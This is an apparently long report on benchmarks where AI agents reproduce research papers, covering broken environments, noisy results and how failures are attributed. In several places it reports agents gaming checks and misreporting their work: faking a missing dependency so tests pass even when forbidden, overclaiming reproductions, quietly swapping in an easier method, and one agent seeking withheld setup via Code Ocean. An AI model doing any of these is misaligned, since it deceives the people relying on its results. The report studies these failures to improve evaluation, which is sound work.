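Whether a broken environment is the agent's problem depends largely on what the benchmark lets the agent change. In the experiment with people, Nadgir and colleagues let the agent change package versions, file paths, outdated function calls and run settings, but not a script's scientific logic. Those terms clearly allow setting the workers to zero, but it is less clear whether they allow replacing a missing package. In another CORE-Bench task, GPT-5.4 could not install a package because of version conflicts, so it wrote a small substitute containing only the definition needed to load the data. It then ran the full original analysis and passed.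 This seems fair, since the scientific work was still done with the original code. In the RECLAIM run that the grader disqualified, the missing package was vLLM, which runs language models, so the substitute had to do part of the experiment.

Some repairs are possible but not allowed. One of Siegel and colleagues' agents tried to open an account on Code Ocean to look up the packages that its task required. The researchers have since blocked the site, because it contains the setup that agents are not given at the Hard level. Similarly, if gated data requires registration and an agent may not register under somebody's name, the agent cannot complete the task, even though a person could fill in the form in two minutes.

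The rule should also require that the agent could discover the repair. The CORE-Bench curve whose value differs between Python 3.6 and Python 3.12 is easy to fix by installing Python 3.6. But if the script finishes under the newer version and produces a plausible curve, the agent sees no error. Unless something in the capsule points to the old version, the agent has no reason to look for a repair, and it would be unfair to expect one it could find only by luck. The repair also has to fit within the time limit. Compiling a large package from source might be feasible in five hours but not in 45 minutes, so a task that is hard in one scaffold can be impossible in another.

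One genuine success is enough to show that a task is possible. GPT-5.4 failed 19 tasks with CORE-Agent, but each has a recorded pass in another scaffold. But agents can fake success. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) built four repositories that nobody could set up honestly, because each needed a package the agent had no legitimate way to obtain. With the SetupX tool and the model Qwen3.5 Plus, the agent faked the package and made the tests pass in all 16 runs without a rule against it, and in 15 of 24 runs where the prompt explicitly forbade it. An agent that can only pass or fail has more reason to invent something. Matter's own simpler setup combined a direct rule with a clear way to stop and report the problem, and none of its 16 runs involved cheating.

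Proving that a task is impossible is harder, because somebody has to search for a repair and not find one. Salunkhe and colleagues did this for papers that had no released code and seemed to lack something essential. They had two AI agents with web search investigate each paper, and rejected it only if neither found a workaround. Two papers stayed eligible because one agent found one. Because they have screened the papers, they give no credit to an agent for reporting a missing file, although the grader can flag the paper for another check. This is fair at the time of screening, but may not be if a link later stops working.

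### What containers and frozen data preserve

The usual protection against bit rot is a container, which packages a program with the software it needs. Docker builds an image from a Dockerfile, and *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (2026) describes the image as a shareable snapshot of a file system. The image preserves the original language version, packages and system libraries, but rebuilding it from the Dockerfile usually downloads them again and gets whatever the servers now offer.

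Dockerfiles therefore also stop working over time. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, tried to build images from 2,000 GitHub repositories with Dockerfiles, and only 56% produced one. Only 2.7% of those images were bit-for-bit identical when rebuilt under ordinary settings. Many of the differences, such as timestamps and leftover log files, are harmless, but others come from unpinned package versions, which can change a result. These were general software projects, so the rate for research code may differ.

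Even a saved image leaves out part of the environment. It uses the host machine's kernel, graphics driver and memory, and an image built for x86 processors won't run directly on RECLAIM's aarch64 nodes. It also can't preserve a website or online service that the program contacts while running. Terminal-Bench supplies its tasks in prepared containers, yet *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. That count includes faulty instructions and tests, but the paper also describes environments that drifted as outside dependencies changed after release.

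A benchmark's container may deliberately have very little installed. RECLAIM's has Python 3.12, tools for compiling code and Nvidia's software for graphics processors, but not PyTorch, because installing the paper's packages is part of the task. Every agent starts from the same container, but two agents that start six months apart may download different packages and face tasks of different difficulty.

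Frozen copies of data solve a narrower problem. A copy stored with the task survives a dead link, and a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, shows whether the file has changed. CORE-Bench's capsules already include data, but that didn't help with the script that fetched its dataset from the web. Licences and privacy rules may forbid a benchmark from copying gated data. A copy also doesn't show whether it is the version the paper used. Even an intact file may be unreadable without old software, like the test data that needed an older set of Python packages. The benchmark's developers then have to keep that software too, though at CORE-Bench's Hard level they can't give it to the agent without removing much of the test.

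## How often is the published result itself out of reach?

A container can preserve the software and a frozen copy can preserve the data, but neither guarantees that rerunning the experiment will give the published number. Several groups have tried to measure how often it does, and their success rates range from 25% to 100% of papers. The rates differ partly because the groups chose different kinds of papers and accepted different things as a match. The reasons for failure also vary, and some are much less serious than others.

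### Why a correct run can miss the number

Training a neural network involves many random choices, such as the starting weights and the order in which the network sees the examples. If the authors recorded the seed, a rerun on the same machine can often repeat them exactly. Without the seed, the published figure is one draw from a range, and an agent that does everything right gets another draw. The paper's conclusion usually still holds. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce 22 highly cited AI papers. Four did not specify their seeds or random number generators, and the team reproduced all four at least in part. However, the team accepted different figures that led to the same conclusion, which a benchmark might not do.

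Even with a fixed seed, a result may not be reproducible on different hardware. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In double precision, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A graphics processor splits a long sum into many parallel calculations, and the order in which it combines them can change between runs or processor models. The differences start in the last decimal places, but thousands of training steps can magnify them until two runs produce noticeably different networks. Gundersen and colleagues point out that authors might therefore get their result every time on their own machines while nobody else can.

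Authors can also report the best of many runs as if it were typical. Suppose a method's accuracy is normally distributed across seeds, with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and a benchmark accepts any result within one point of the published figure. If the paper reports 80.0%, a single correct run passes about 79% of the time. If it instead reports the best of ten seeds, that figure will typically be about 81.2%, and a single correct run passes only about 40% of the time. An agent that reports the average of its own ten seeds passes even less often, about 21% of the time, because its average will usually be close to 80%.

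Readers can rarely tell from a paper whether this happened. Schaeffer (2026) alleges that a paper chosen for an oral presentation at ICLR 2025, another large machine learning conference, made a new method of sampling text from language models look better than it was. He alleges cherry-picked scores, missing baseline data and incorrect statistical tests, among other faults. Researchers can also favor the best run without meaning to, if they keep adjusting a method until the score looks right and then stop.

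Sometimes the released code or weights are not the ones that produced the paper's results. Authors tidy their code before publishing it, keep developing it afterwards, or leave out the script for one table. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had a language model agent compare the paper with the code for 100 randomly chosen empirical papers. The agent could retrieve released code for 87 of them, but it found the code behind every result it traced for only 8. It reported 609 discrepancies, with a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them medium or high severity. Many involved missing code or code that did not match the paper's description.

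Eleven machine learning researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged 10% to be wrong or trivial, so most of the reported problems are probably real. The check is weaker evidence for the figure of 8 papers, because the agent could have overlooked a script that was there. A missing script also doesn't make a result unreproducible if a competent reader can rewrite the script.

The last cause is error, which can be a bug, a mistake in a proof or a wrong figure in the text. The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* raises the possibility that a bug in the authors' code improved their results, in which case only an agent that reruns the code is likely to recover the published number. If the text gives a wrong figure, neither rerunning the code nor reimplementing the method will reproduce it. *Falsification logbook*, one participant's entry in a 2026 reproduction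 challenge, disputes a paper's statement that a score falls by 45% as a reasoning task becomes more complex. According to the entry, the paper's own data show a fall of 26 percentage points, or 35% of the starting score. If that is right, no experiment that agrees with the paper's tables can produce the 45%.

Differences in seeds and hardware scatter results around a central value, so a sensible tolerance covers most of that variation. Selective reporting, code changes and errors can move the published figure away from what the described method produces, and the agent can't close that gap by working more carefully.

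### Papers with released code and data

Reproduction can fail even with the original code and data, though having both removes much of the guesswork. Arvan, Pina and Parde (2022), in *Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics*, tried to reproduce eight natural language processing papers from their released code and data, and succeeded with two (25%). They proposed that authors share the whole experiment as a self-contained package that others can run. Gundersen and colleagues cite this result alongside two earlier studies that repeated 26% and 32% of their selected papers by running released code.

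Gundersen and colleagues' own results were much better. They started with the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, and dropped eight of the 30 because they could not get the data or the hardware. They spent up to 40 hours on each remaining paper and did not contact the authors. They used the released code for seven papers, writing only the missing parts, and reimplemented the method for the 15 that came with data alone.

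They counted each method on each dataset as a separate experiment. A result was identical if it matched the original, consistent if the figures differed but supported the same conclusion, and failed if it did neither. The outcomes for whole papers were as follows:

| Outcome | Code and data | Data only |
|---|---|---|
| All finished experiments were identical or consistent | 5 | 1 |
| Some were identical or consistent and some failed | 1 | 4 |
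| All finished experiments failed | 1 | 5 |
| No experiment produced a result | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | **7** | **15** |

Counting full and partial successes, they reproduced 86% of the papers with code and data and 33% of those with data alone. The sample is small, and if code made no difference, a gap at least this big would still turn up about 6% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). Authors who release their code may also be more careful in other ways. Even so, releasing code probably helps.

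The criteria for full and partial success are lenient. The team finished every experiment for only three of the 22 papers, and ran out of time on 12. One paper with code counts as a full success because the only one of its ten experiments that the team finished gave a consistent result. One paper without code counts as a partial success with one consistent result and seven failures.

The failures are just as uncertain. In five of the papers that came with data but no code, every finished experiment failed, but three of those papers had only one finished experiment. Another five of these papers produced no result. The team ran out of time on three, and the other two did not explain the method well enough to follow. These five give no evidence that the published numbers are wrong or lost. A current agent would write the missing code much faster, so a good part of this 67% failure rate reflects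 what people could do in 40 hours.

For a benchmark, the split between identical and consistent results is more important than the success rate. The percentages in Gundersen and colleagues' table imply that they finished 45 experiments on the seven papers with code and data. Nine were identical, 11 were consistent and 25 failed. One paper accounts for 24 of the 25 failures, so a benchmark that drew its target from that paper would probably have an impossible task. The other six papers would cause little trouble if the benchmark tested only their conclusions. But all nine identical results came from two papers, so a benchmark that required exact figures would have to reject the remaining results or set a tolerance wide enough to admit them.

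Problems with data were the most reliable sign of failure. The team reproduced none of the five papers whose online dataset did not match the one described, and none of the four that did not explain how the authors had split the data for training and testing. They had at least partial success with all three papers where they could not tell which version of the released code the authors had used. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense, because using a different dataset changes the experiment, while a slightly different version of the code often leads to the same conclusion.

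The rates of 25% and 86% differ widely, but they come from only eight and seven papers, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap. The interval is 3% to 65% for two successes in eight, and 42% to almost 100% for six in seven. The studies also measured different things. Gundersen and colleagues describe the lower rates as the share of papers that researchers could repeat by running the released materials, whereas their own study filled in missing code and accepted partial success.

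### Award winners and social science papers

The highest rates come from the 20-paper experiment in which Nadgir and colleagues compared people with and without an agent. Ten were machine learning papers that had won awards at major conferences since 2011. The other ten were social science papers from a dataset published by the Institute for Replication, an organisation that checks published research. At least one attempt matched the target for eight of the ten machine learning papers and for all ten social science papers.

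The two papers that nobody matched were *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 paper on breaking defences against adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), and *Latxa*, a 2024 paper that presents a Basque language model and a set of tests for it. The failed attempts do not prove that the published results are wrong, because each attempt had a three-hour limit and the team could compare results only with the numbers in the papers. Without verified answers, a match shows only that the printed number can be recovered, not that it is correct.

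Several features of the study made success more likely. Each paper had only one target, a single table or figure. The selected papers had to have specific results to compare against, use Python or R, and need less than an estimated 45 minutes of computing. A paper counted as matched if any of its two or three attempts succeeded. However, Nadgir and colleagues deliberately included two social science papers that the Institute for Replication had judged to fall short of a perfect reproduction. They matched the chosen target for these as well, which is possible because a paper with one unrecoverable result can have many others that reproduce correctly.

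Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge that award-winning papers may be better documented than most, but they can still be disputed. *Position* (2025), which argues that machine learning conferences should have a track for refutations and critiques, lists prominent work that reputable researchers have publicly contested, including an ICML 2022 Outstanding Paper on data condensation and privacy. Such disputes are often about what a result means, and a number can be reproducible even if the conclusion drawn from it is wrong.

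The ten out of ten for social science is also better than the field's usual record. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that checked 64 articles published in *Psychological Science* in 2024 and 2025. When the teams started from the authors' final dataset, 58.2% of the articles were fully reproducible, 32.8% partly and 9.0% not at all. When they started from the raw data, the shares were 28.4%, 34.3% and 37.3%.

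The teams often had more trouble with the earlier steps, such as cleaning the data, excluding participants and constructing the variables, than with the final analysis. So when a benchmark describes a task as having "code and data available", that can mean a finished table that needs one command, or a folder of raw files and an incomplete account of how the authors turned them into that table. By Brodeur and colleagues' figures, supplying the finished table about doubles the share of articles that are fully reproducible, but it also removes the hardest part of the work.

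### The ICML 2026 challenge

By far the largest attempt used coding agents. From 15 July to 2 August 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and alphaXiv, which makes software for reproducing papers with agents, ran a public challenge to reproduce papers accepted at ICML 2026. Participants pointed an agent at a paper and published a logbook of its experiments and results. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers, covering 35,908 extracted claims.

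At least one claim was verified in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) were fully reproduced. In 23%, at least one claim was falsified or contested, and independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers (11%). These groups overlap because a paper can have both verified and falsified claims. The 49% with no verified claim also include many papers whose checks were inconclusive, often because the authors had not released something essential or the test was too small.

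The verdicts came from a program called the Logbook Judge. Under Hugging Face's (2026) rules, a logbook earned two points for each claim it fully reproduced or fully falsified, one point for each it reproduced at "toy" scale, and nothing otherwise. The organisers promised to check the winners' results themselves but left the other verdicts to the program. Replying to ProCreations, the second-place participant, a commenter who had counted the public data again found that one language model, GLM-5.2, had judged every logbook.

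The top two participants had 363 and 352 counted logbooks, or about 19 a day each for the length of the challenge, which suggests that many logbooks received little human attention. The scoring rule did not favour agreement with the paper, since a refutation earned as much as a confirmation. But an "inconclusive" result earned nothing, which gave participants a reason to present weak evidence as a definite result.

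The same recount found 405 claims across 240 papers that had been both verified and falsified. Other participants' agents verified 142 of the 267 claims that ProCreations' agent falsified. One of these was a corollary that covered values of a parameter α up to and including 2/3. ProCreations' agent tested α = 2/3 and found that the corollary failed there. Another participant's agent tested four values between 0.1 and 0.5, where the corollary held, and attributed a miss at 0.66 to slow convergence.

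The judge accepted both logbooks because each had evidence for its conclusion. As the commenter pointed out, a verdict in this challenge applies to the logbook, not the paper. A single valid counterexample at the endpoint would make the corollary false, however many tests succeeded elsewhere, so someone who wanted to know whether the corollary was true would have to check the counterexample.

### How a small test can seem to refute a claim

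Few participants had the resources to repeat a large experiment in full. Their agents often used less data, a smaller model or a shorter training run, any of which can make a true claim look false.

The simplest problem is noise. Suppose a paper reports that a new method answers 73% of test questions correctly and the old one 70%, and that both figures are accurate. An agent that tests each method on a separate random sample of 10,000 questions will almost always find that the new method scores higher. With samples of only 100 questions, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 6.4 points, more than twice the 3-point improvement, so the new method will do no better than the old one about a third of the time. A logbook that records this as a failure to reproduce the improvement describes its own run accurately but provides very little evidence about the paper.

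A larger sample won't help if the effect appears only under conditions the replication doesn't meet. A technique for stabilising the training of very large networks may do nothing for a small one that already trains smoothly. A method that beats the baseline after 100,000 training steps may trail it after 1,000. In these cases, a small experiment can produce a clear, repeatable result that doesn't test the published claim.

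Some replication attempts barely test the paper's claim. JIghomena's entry in the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge* examined a paper about whether training a model with automatically checked rewards leads it to deceive. The entry gave five maths problems to Claude Haiku 4.5, an already trained model, which solved two. That result can neither support nor refute a claim about the effects of training. JIghomena expected only toy-scale credit and marked one claim inconclusive because testing it required access to the training.

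The organisers tried to keep small tests separate from full ones. Their guide for the agents, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, asked for at least one scaled experiment where feasible, and told agents to label reduced versions as toys and explain what had prevented the real experiment. But it let agents replace a closed model with a similar open one, provided that the model was not the paper's own contribution and that the logbook recorded the change. A test with such a replacement could still count as full. This was practical, since few participants would pay for thousands of calls to a commercial model, but a prompt or technique that helps one model may not help another.

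Small tests can also wrongly support a claim. Abid's list of confirmed faults includes counterexamples that appear only late in a process, which short experiments had missed. It also includes a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function (the quantity that training minimises) that differed between the theory and the code, and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens, the filler that makes texts equally long for processing. Some authors whom the organisers contacted confirmed the findings and began corrections, but later review overturned some of the supposed falsifications. The challenge therefore found real errors, but its 23% counts papers with a problem to investigate, not papers with a wrong result.

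### What the rates mean for a benchmark

These percentages don't measure the share of impossible tasks in a benchmark, partly because most of them describe papers, while a benchmark usually scores particular results. If every paper had five claims, and each claim independently had a 5% chance of receiving a falsified or contested verdict, about 23% of papers would have at least one such claim, the same share as in the ICML challenge. A benchmark that chose one claim at random from each paper would pick a falsified or contested one only 5% of the time. This is only an illustration, because real errors tend to cluster, as the paper with 24 failed experiments shows. But a paper that someone has "failed to reproduce" may still contain plenty of good targets.

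The way each group chose its papers also affects its results. Gundersen and colleagues chose highly cited papers, Nadgir and colleagues chose award winners with short running times, and the challenge's participants chose whatever they liked. The first two samples probably make research look more reproducible than it is. The challenge could be biased in either direction, because participants could look for papers that were easy to confirm or easy to refute. The papers Gundersen and colleagues chose also date from 2012 to 2016, before the major conferences introduced checklists that encourage authors to share code and data.

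A replication attempt can fail because the result is out of reach, but also because of a bug in the new code, a misread paper or a time limit. The failure rate in a sample is therefore usually higher than the share of results that are out of reach. Successful attempts are more informative, because they show that a result can be reproduced. At least 18 of Nadgir and colleagues' 20 targets were evidently possible to reproduce, and it is unclear whether the other two were.

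How much these findings apply to a benchmark depends on its design. Siegel and colleagues' filter removed most of the papers that would have failed in a study like Arvan, Pina and Parde's, so we can infer almost nothing about CORE-Bench's tasks from the 25% success rate. PaperBench is closer to Gundersen and colleagues' study, because its rubrics generally grade results on whether they follow the paper's trends. A replication that produces a different figure but reaches the same conclusion should earn most of the marks.

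RECLAIM is the benchmark most exposed to unreachable results, since it takes its targets from the papers and includes papers without working code. Its papers come from NeurIPS 2025, and an audit by Iversen and colleagues of a random sample from that conference suggests that missing code and mismatches are common there. The audit did not measure how often these problems change a headline number beyond a given tolerance. They may explain some of the near misses by RECLAIM's agents, but it is impossible to tell which ones from a general rate.

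## When an agent misses the target, is the agent or the paper at fault?

If an agent gets 39% where the paper reports 46%, the agent may have made a mistake, the paper may have left something out, or the result may vary so much that even a careful repeat often misses it. Salunkhe and colleagues faced this problem with RECLAIM, whose agents missed the target in more than four-fifths of their runs.

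### How RECLAIM sets and grades a task

RECLAIM's three tiers are Run, for papers released with code, data and weights; Retrain, for those without weights; and Reimplement, for those without code. Salunkhe and colleagues estimate that the 33 Reimplement targets need 630 hours in total on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, while the 34 Run targets need 143. Missing code may therefore not be the only reason for lower scores at the Reimplement tier.

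Before any agent starts, Salunkhe and colleagues choose the experiment in the paper that needs the fewest resources while still supporting the central claim, and fix its result as the target. The agent is told the metric, the reported value and what the value covers, but has to work out the settings from the paper. For 62 of the 100 papers, the target is a single number. A run matches it if the result is within the tolerance stated in the paper, or within 5% of the number if none is stated. Most of the other targets require the agent to beat a baseline or clear a threshold.

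Claude Sonnet 5, a model from Anthropic, then audits each run by reading its logs and saved outputs. It can recompute a score from them, but it doesn't repeat the experiment. It rates each run from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counts as a reproduction. The agents' own verdicts would not be reliable enough to replace this audit. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 reproductions but the auditor counted only 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and the auditor counted 27.

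Three people also graded the runs, one person per run, without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor's verdicts on which runs were reproductions matched theirs with an F1 of 0.82. (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect agreement.) If the people passed 73 runs, as the auditor did, then about 60 runs passed with both, so some of the verdicts are probably wrong.

Four models attempted each paper once, for a total of 400 attempts. The best reproduction rate was 41% at the Run tier, 27% at the Retrain tier and 15% at the Reimplement tier. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best at the Run tier and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 at the Reimplement tier, and the two tied at the Retrain tier. With one attempt per paper, the difference between 41% and 27% could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's drop from 41% at the Run tier to 12% at the Reimplement tier is much harder to explain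 by chance. Salunkhe and colleagues did not test Claude, GPT or Gemini models as agents because of the cost, so these rates are a poor guide to what the strongest agents of 2026 can do.

### What happened in the 400 runs

A language model read the record of each run and gave the run one main label. The table compares the two weaker agents, MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen3.6-27B, with the two stronger ones, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Muse Spark 1.2.

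| What happened | Weaker agents | Stronger agents | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the result | 23 | 49 | 72 |
| Ran the right experiment but landed outside the tolerance | 23 | 53 | 76 |
| Rebuilt the method without checking it against the paper | 43 | 20 | 63 |
| Ran a different experiment from the target | 27 | 19 | 46 |
| Measured the wrong model, dataset, data split or scale | 17 | 21 | 38 |
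| Started the experiment but got no number | 25 | 6 | 31 |
| Never got the software working | 19 | 5 | 24 |
| Never launched the experiment | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Reported a number found in the released files | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| No label | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| **Total** | **200** | **200** | **400** |

One run that the auditor passed has a different label, so the table shows 72 reproductions instead of 73.

The labels describe only what the agent did. If screening missed a fault in a paper, the resulting failure will be labeled as though it were the agent's.

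Near misses, where the agent ran the right experiment but its result fell outside the tolerance, make up 13% of the weaker agents' failures and 35% of the stronger agents'. Better agents make fewer obvious mistakes, so a larger share of their failures are hard to explain.

### Failures that are clearly the agent's

In 63 runs, the agent wrote its own version of all or part of the method and never properly checked any stage against a number from the paper. In one case, the paper reported 61.4% accuracy for a simple baseline and 65.9% for the new method. MiniMax-M2.7's version of the baseline reached only 54.21%. The agent should have treated that shortfall as a sign that something was wrong with its setup, but it carried on and got 40.82% with the full method.

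The agent was at fault for ignoring the warning, but the target may still have been unreachable. The paper had no released code, and a detail missing from its text could have caused the gap in the baseline. The same doubt applies to many of the 63 runs, since 38 were at the Reimplement tier.

Checking can be built into the agent's instructions. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) describes a workflow in which the agent turns each claim into a target, records evidence for it, and can finish only when that evidence is in place. *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, a summary of the work, reports that in twelve runs on four papers, the agent matched all 158 targets it had recorded. The test was small and the agent listed its own targets, so the result is not comparable with RECLAIM's rates, but it suggests that many unchecked rebuilds are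 avoidable.

Some substitutions are even harder to excuse. One task, based on a paper about the inner workings of language models, required DeepSeek-V4-Flash to test a specific variant of a method. Before writing any code, the agent chose a different variant because it was easier to implement, and it never measured the one the task required.

Failed runs also used only 29% of their compute on average. The grants were generous, so this is only weak evidence that agents gave up early. Salunkhe and colleagues estimate that the targets need about 45% of all the compute granted, so even a perfect agent would leave more than half unused. The twelve most compute-intensive papers provide stronger evidence. Their experiments should take about 56% of the compute granted, but the agents used 6.2% and reproduced one result in 48 attempts. Unless the estimates are far too high, most of those attempts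 never included the full experiment.

### The 76 near misses

Salunkhe and colleagues say they cannot separate agent error from seed and hardware variation in these runs, because no person has reproduced the papers on their cluster.

MiniMax-M2.7, for example, tried to replicate SemCoT, a method for speeding up a language model's reasoning. The agent ran the paper's own pipeline and got 39% of a set of maths word problems right. The paper reports about 46%, so the 5% tolerance runs from 43.7% to 48.3%. The paper also describes 300 test problems, but the released file contains 200. If the method's true accuracy is 46% and the 200 problems are a random sample, a correct run would land within the tolerance only about 48% of the time, because of the choice of problems alone. It would score 39% or lower only about 3% of the time, so something else probably contributed. Another training run might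 have shown how much the result varies. The agent estimated that a second full experiment would take about two hours, and it had 31 hours left, but it stopped and reported the 39%.

The agent clearly made a mistake in at least one of the 76 runs. The target involved comparing a new way of training a language model with a baseline, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's own time limit stopped the baseline after 205 training steps.

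The tier is some evidence of the cause. Of the near misses, 37 were at the Retrain tier, where a different seed produces a different model. Seeds usually matter less for the 24 at the Run tier, because most of those tasks use a model the authors already trained. The likelier causes there are a wrong setting, a software change or a missing instruction.

In seven papers, the released settings differ from the reported ones, so an agent could miss the target by following either version. With four agents per paper, this conflict could have arisen in up to 28 runs. The stronger agents also measured the wrong model or data slightly more often than the weaker ones, which we would expect if unclear releases were partly responsible. But MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2 made 28 of the 38 errors of this kind, even though the agents all worked on the same papers, so the agents' behavior must matter too.

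Bugs in released code can even let a careless agent pass. In the code for LayerNorm Scaling, a method for training deep language models, a renamed option stopped the method from ever switching on. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the bug by comparing the code with an earlier copy in the paper's supplement. After fixing it, the agent got a perplexity of 24.93, against 25.76 in the paper. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The agent also trained a model without the method and got 25.07. Both results are within 5% of the paper's, so an agent could have hit the target without using the method.

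A bug in the release and a mistake by the agent can also combine. The script for a route-planning method called TTPL has an option that stays on even when the user sets it to "False". Qwen3.6-27B worked this out but reported its result as if the option had been off.

In another case, the fault seems to lie with the task, not the agent or the paper. DeepSeek-V4-Flash evaluated the released model for CQ-DINO, an object detector, and got 46.3, the same as the paper's figure. The auditor failed the run because the benchmark's entry described training the model for 24 epochs. But the agent never received that entry's configuration, and its instructions were to score a released model instead of retraining it. The benchmark's time estimate for the whole task was also only 0.64 hours, which hardly suggests a long training run.

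### Tracing mismatches in social science

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, tried to find the cause of each mismatch by comparing the agent's code with the original code. They used 48 economics and political science papers that the Institute for Replication had classified as fully reproducible, so they had good reason to think someone with the original code could reproduce the results.

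Kohler and colleagues had a language model extract a description of each paper's methods, without the results. They then gave agents the description, the data and blank copies of the tables, but not the paper or its code. They tested seven combinations of model and scaffold. The best, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, got the right sign for 91% of the regression coefficients it produced, or 74% if missing ones count as wrong, and 43% of its coefficients were within 2% of the published values.

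For the mismatches, a language model looked for differences between the two sets of code. A further check determined whether each difference came from the paper, the extracted description or the agent's work. More than three-quarters of the differences had a specific cause, most often a paper that omitted or misdescribed something the authors' code did. Agent errors were the second most common cause, though a fairly minor one for the strongest agents. The rest came from missing data and mistakes in the extracted descriptions.

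These results suggest that incomplete papers are a bigger obstacle than weak agents, at least in this field. But the number of faults attributed to papers depends on the agent. One paper didn't explain how its data coded political parties. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code assumed that 100 meant Democrat, which caused a mismatch, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly assumed 200 and avoided it. As Kohler and colleagues point out, stronger agents have fewer mismatches blamed on papers because they are better at guessing what the papers leave out.

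The checker's attributions can also be inconsistent. One table came from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect works through an intermediate cause. Several agents replaced it with simpler calculations. The checker faulted Claude Opus 4.6 for departing from the description, but faulted the paper when GPT-5.4 in OpenCode made a similar substitution. Both agents had the same description, so at least one of these verdicts is doubtful.

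The method also suits social science better than machine learning. A regression on fixed data normally gives the same answer every time, so a mismatch usually comes from the code or data. In machine learning, a RECLAIM agent can run the original code unchanged and still get a different number.

### How to apportion blame

Rerunning the paper's code on the agent's machine is often the cheapest test, and it should be possible for most of the 61 near misses at the Run and Retrain tiers. Several runs with different seeds would show how much the result varies. Suppose a paper reports 80%, the tolerance is four points either way and the agent gets 74%. If five runs of the paper's code score between 79% and 81%, the agent probably changed something important. If all five score about 74%, the agent did as well as the released code allows. If they range from 73% to 84%, one miss is weak evidence about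 either the agent or the paper. The targets for 59 of RECLAIM's papers each need at most eight hours of computing, so five runs would cost at most $80 at the benchmark's price of $2 an hour.

If the authors' code also misses the target, this test cannot show whether the cause is the hardware, newer software or the published number. Repeating it on the authors' type of machine with their package versions would help separate these causes. Neither test helps much if the released code differs from the code used for the paper, as it may for LayerNorm Scaling.

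A human attempt can also cover papers without code. For a fair comparison, the person needs the same files, machine and computing budget as the agent, and shouldn't see the agent's work. A success shows that the target can be reached, although if the result is noisy, the person may just have been luckier. One failure is weak evidence, but if several experts fail in the same way, the paper is more likely to be at fault. Salunkhe and colleagues decided against reproducing every paper by hand because of the effort. A smaller study could cover only the papers with near misses. There are at least 27 of these, because Muse Spark 1.2 alone had near misses on that many.

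Agreement among agents is easier to check, because the runs already exist. If several agents reach the same wrong number by different routes, the paper or the target should be checked. If one agent properly reproduces the result, the others' failures need another explanation. At least 27 of RECLAIM's papers have results that no agent reproduced, so those papers are a sensible place to look for impossible targets.

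However, models learn from much of the same material, so agents may agree because they fill a gap in a paper with the same wrong default. In Kohler and colleagues' study, pairs of agents earned the same grade on between 33% and 59% of papers, and the pair that agreed most often was GPT-5.4 in two different scaffolds. Two agents can also earn the same grade with different numbers.

Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. Kohler and colleagues had two agents attempt 20 papers three times each. Between pairs of runs by the same agent, about half of the coefficients differed by more than 1.96 of the paper's standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance. So when one agent succeeds and another fails, the difference may be partly luck. In Abid's account of the ICML challenge, 242 papers had conflicting results, but the teams may not have tested the same thing. Anyone comparing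 agents needs to look at their settings and measured values as well as their verdicts.

Sometimes only a paper's authors can say whether the agent or the paper is at fault. For one Reimplement-tier paper, Muse Spark 1.2 wrote an optimiser from the paper's update rule. After two passes through the data, its network classified less than 12% of images correctly, when guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. A standard optimiser reached 83% in the same time. The agent's version of the rule multiplies the gradient by the learning rate twice, which makes the training steps tiny when that rate is small. The paper's notation may be misleading, the rule may need a much larger learning rate, or the agent may have misread it. An author could probably settle this in one line. The agent used the standard optimiser instead and reported 89.26% against a target of 79.01%, and the auditor gave it zero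 for replacing the method.

Authors may not reply, though, or may no longer remember what they ran, and they have a reason to defend their number, so it is best to test their answers. If an author supplies a missing setting and several new runs land close to the published figure, the omission probably caused the miss. If the new runs still miss, the agent may have a bug, or the author may have remembered the wrong setting.

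## What happened when agents neared the top of CORE-Bench?

RECLAIM's agents failed so often, and for so many reasons, that nobody could tell how many failures were due to faulty tasks. In late 2025, an agent passed so many of CORE-Bench's tasks that the benchmark's developers could check the remaining failures by hand, and they found that most were not the agent's fault.

### From 21% to 78%

When Siegel and colleagues released CORE-Bench in September 2024, their best agent, CORE-Agent with GPT-4o, solved 21% of the Hard tasks, averaged over three runs. The same model in AutoGPT, a general-purpose scaffold, solved about 7%. CORE-Agent was also unreliable, solving 31% of the tasks at least once in three attempts but only 9% all three times.

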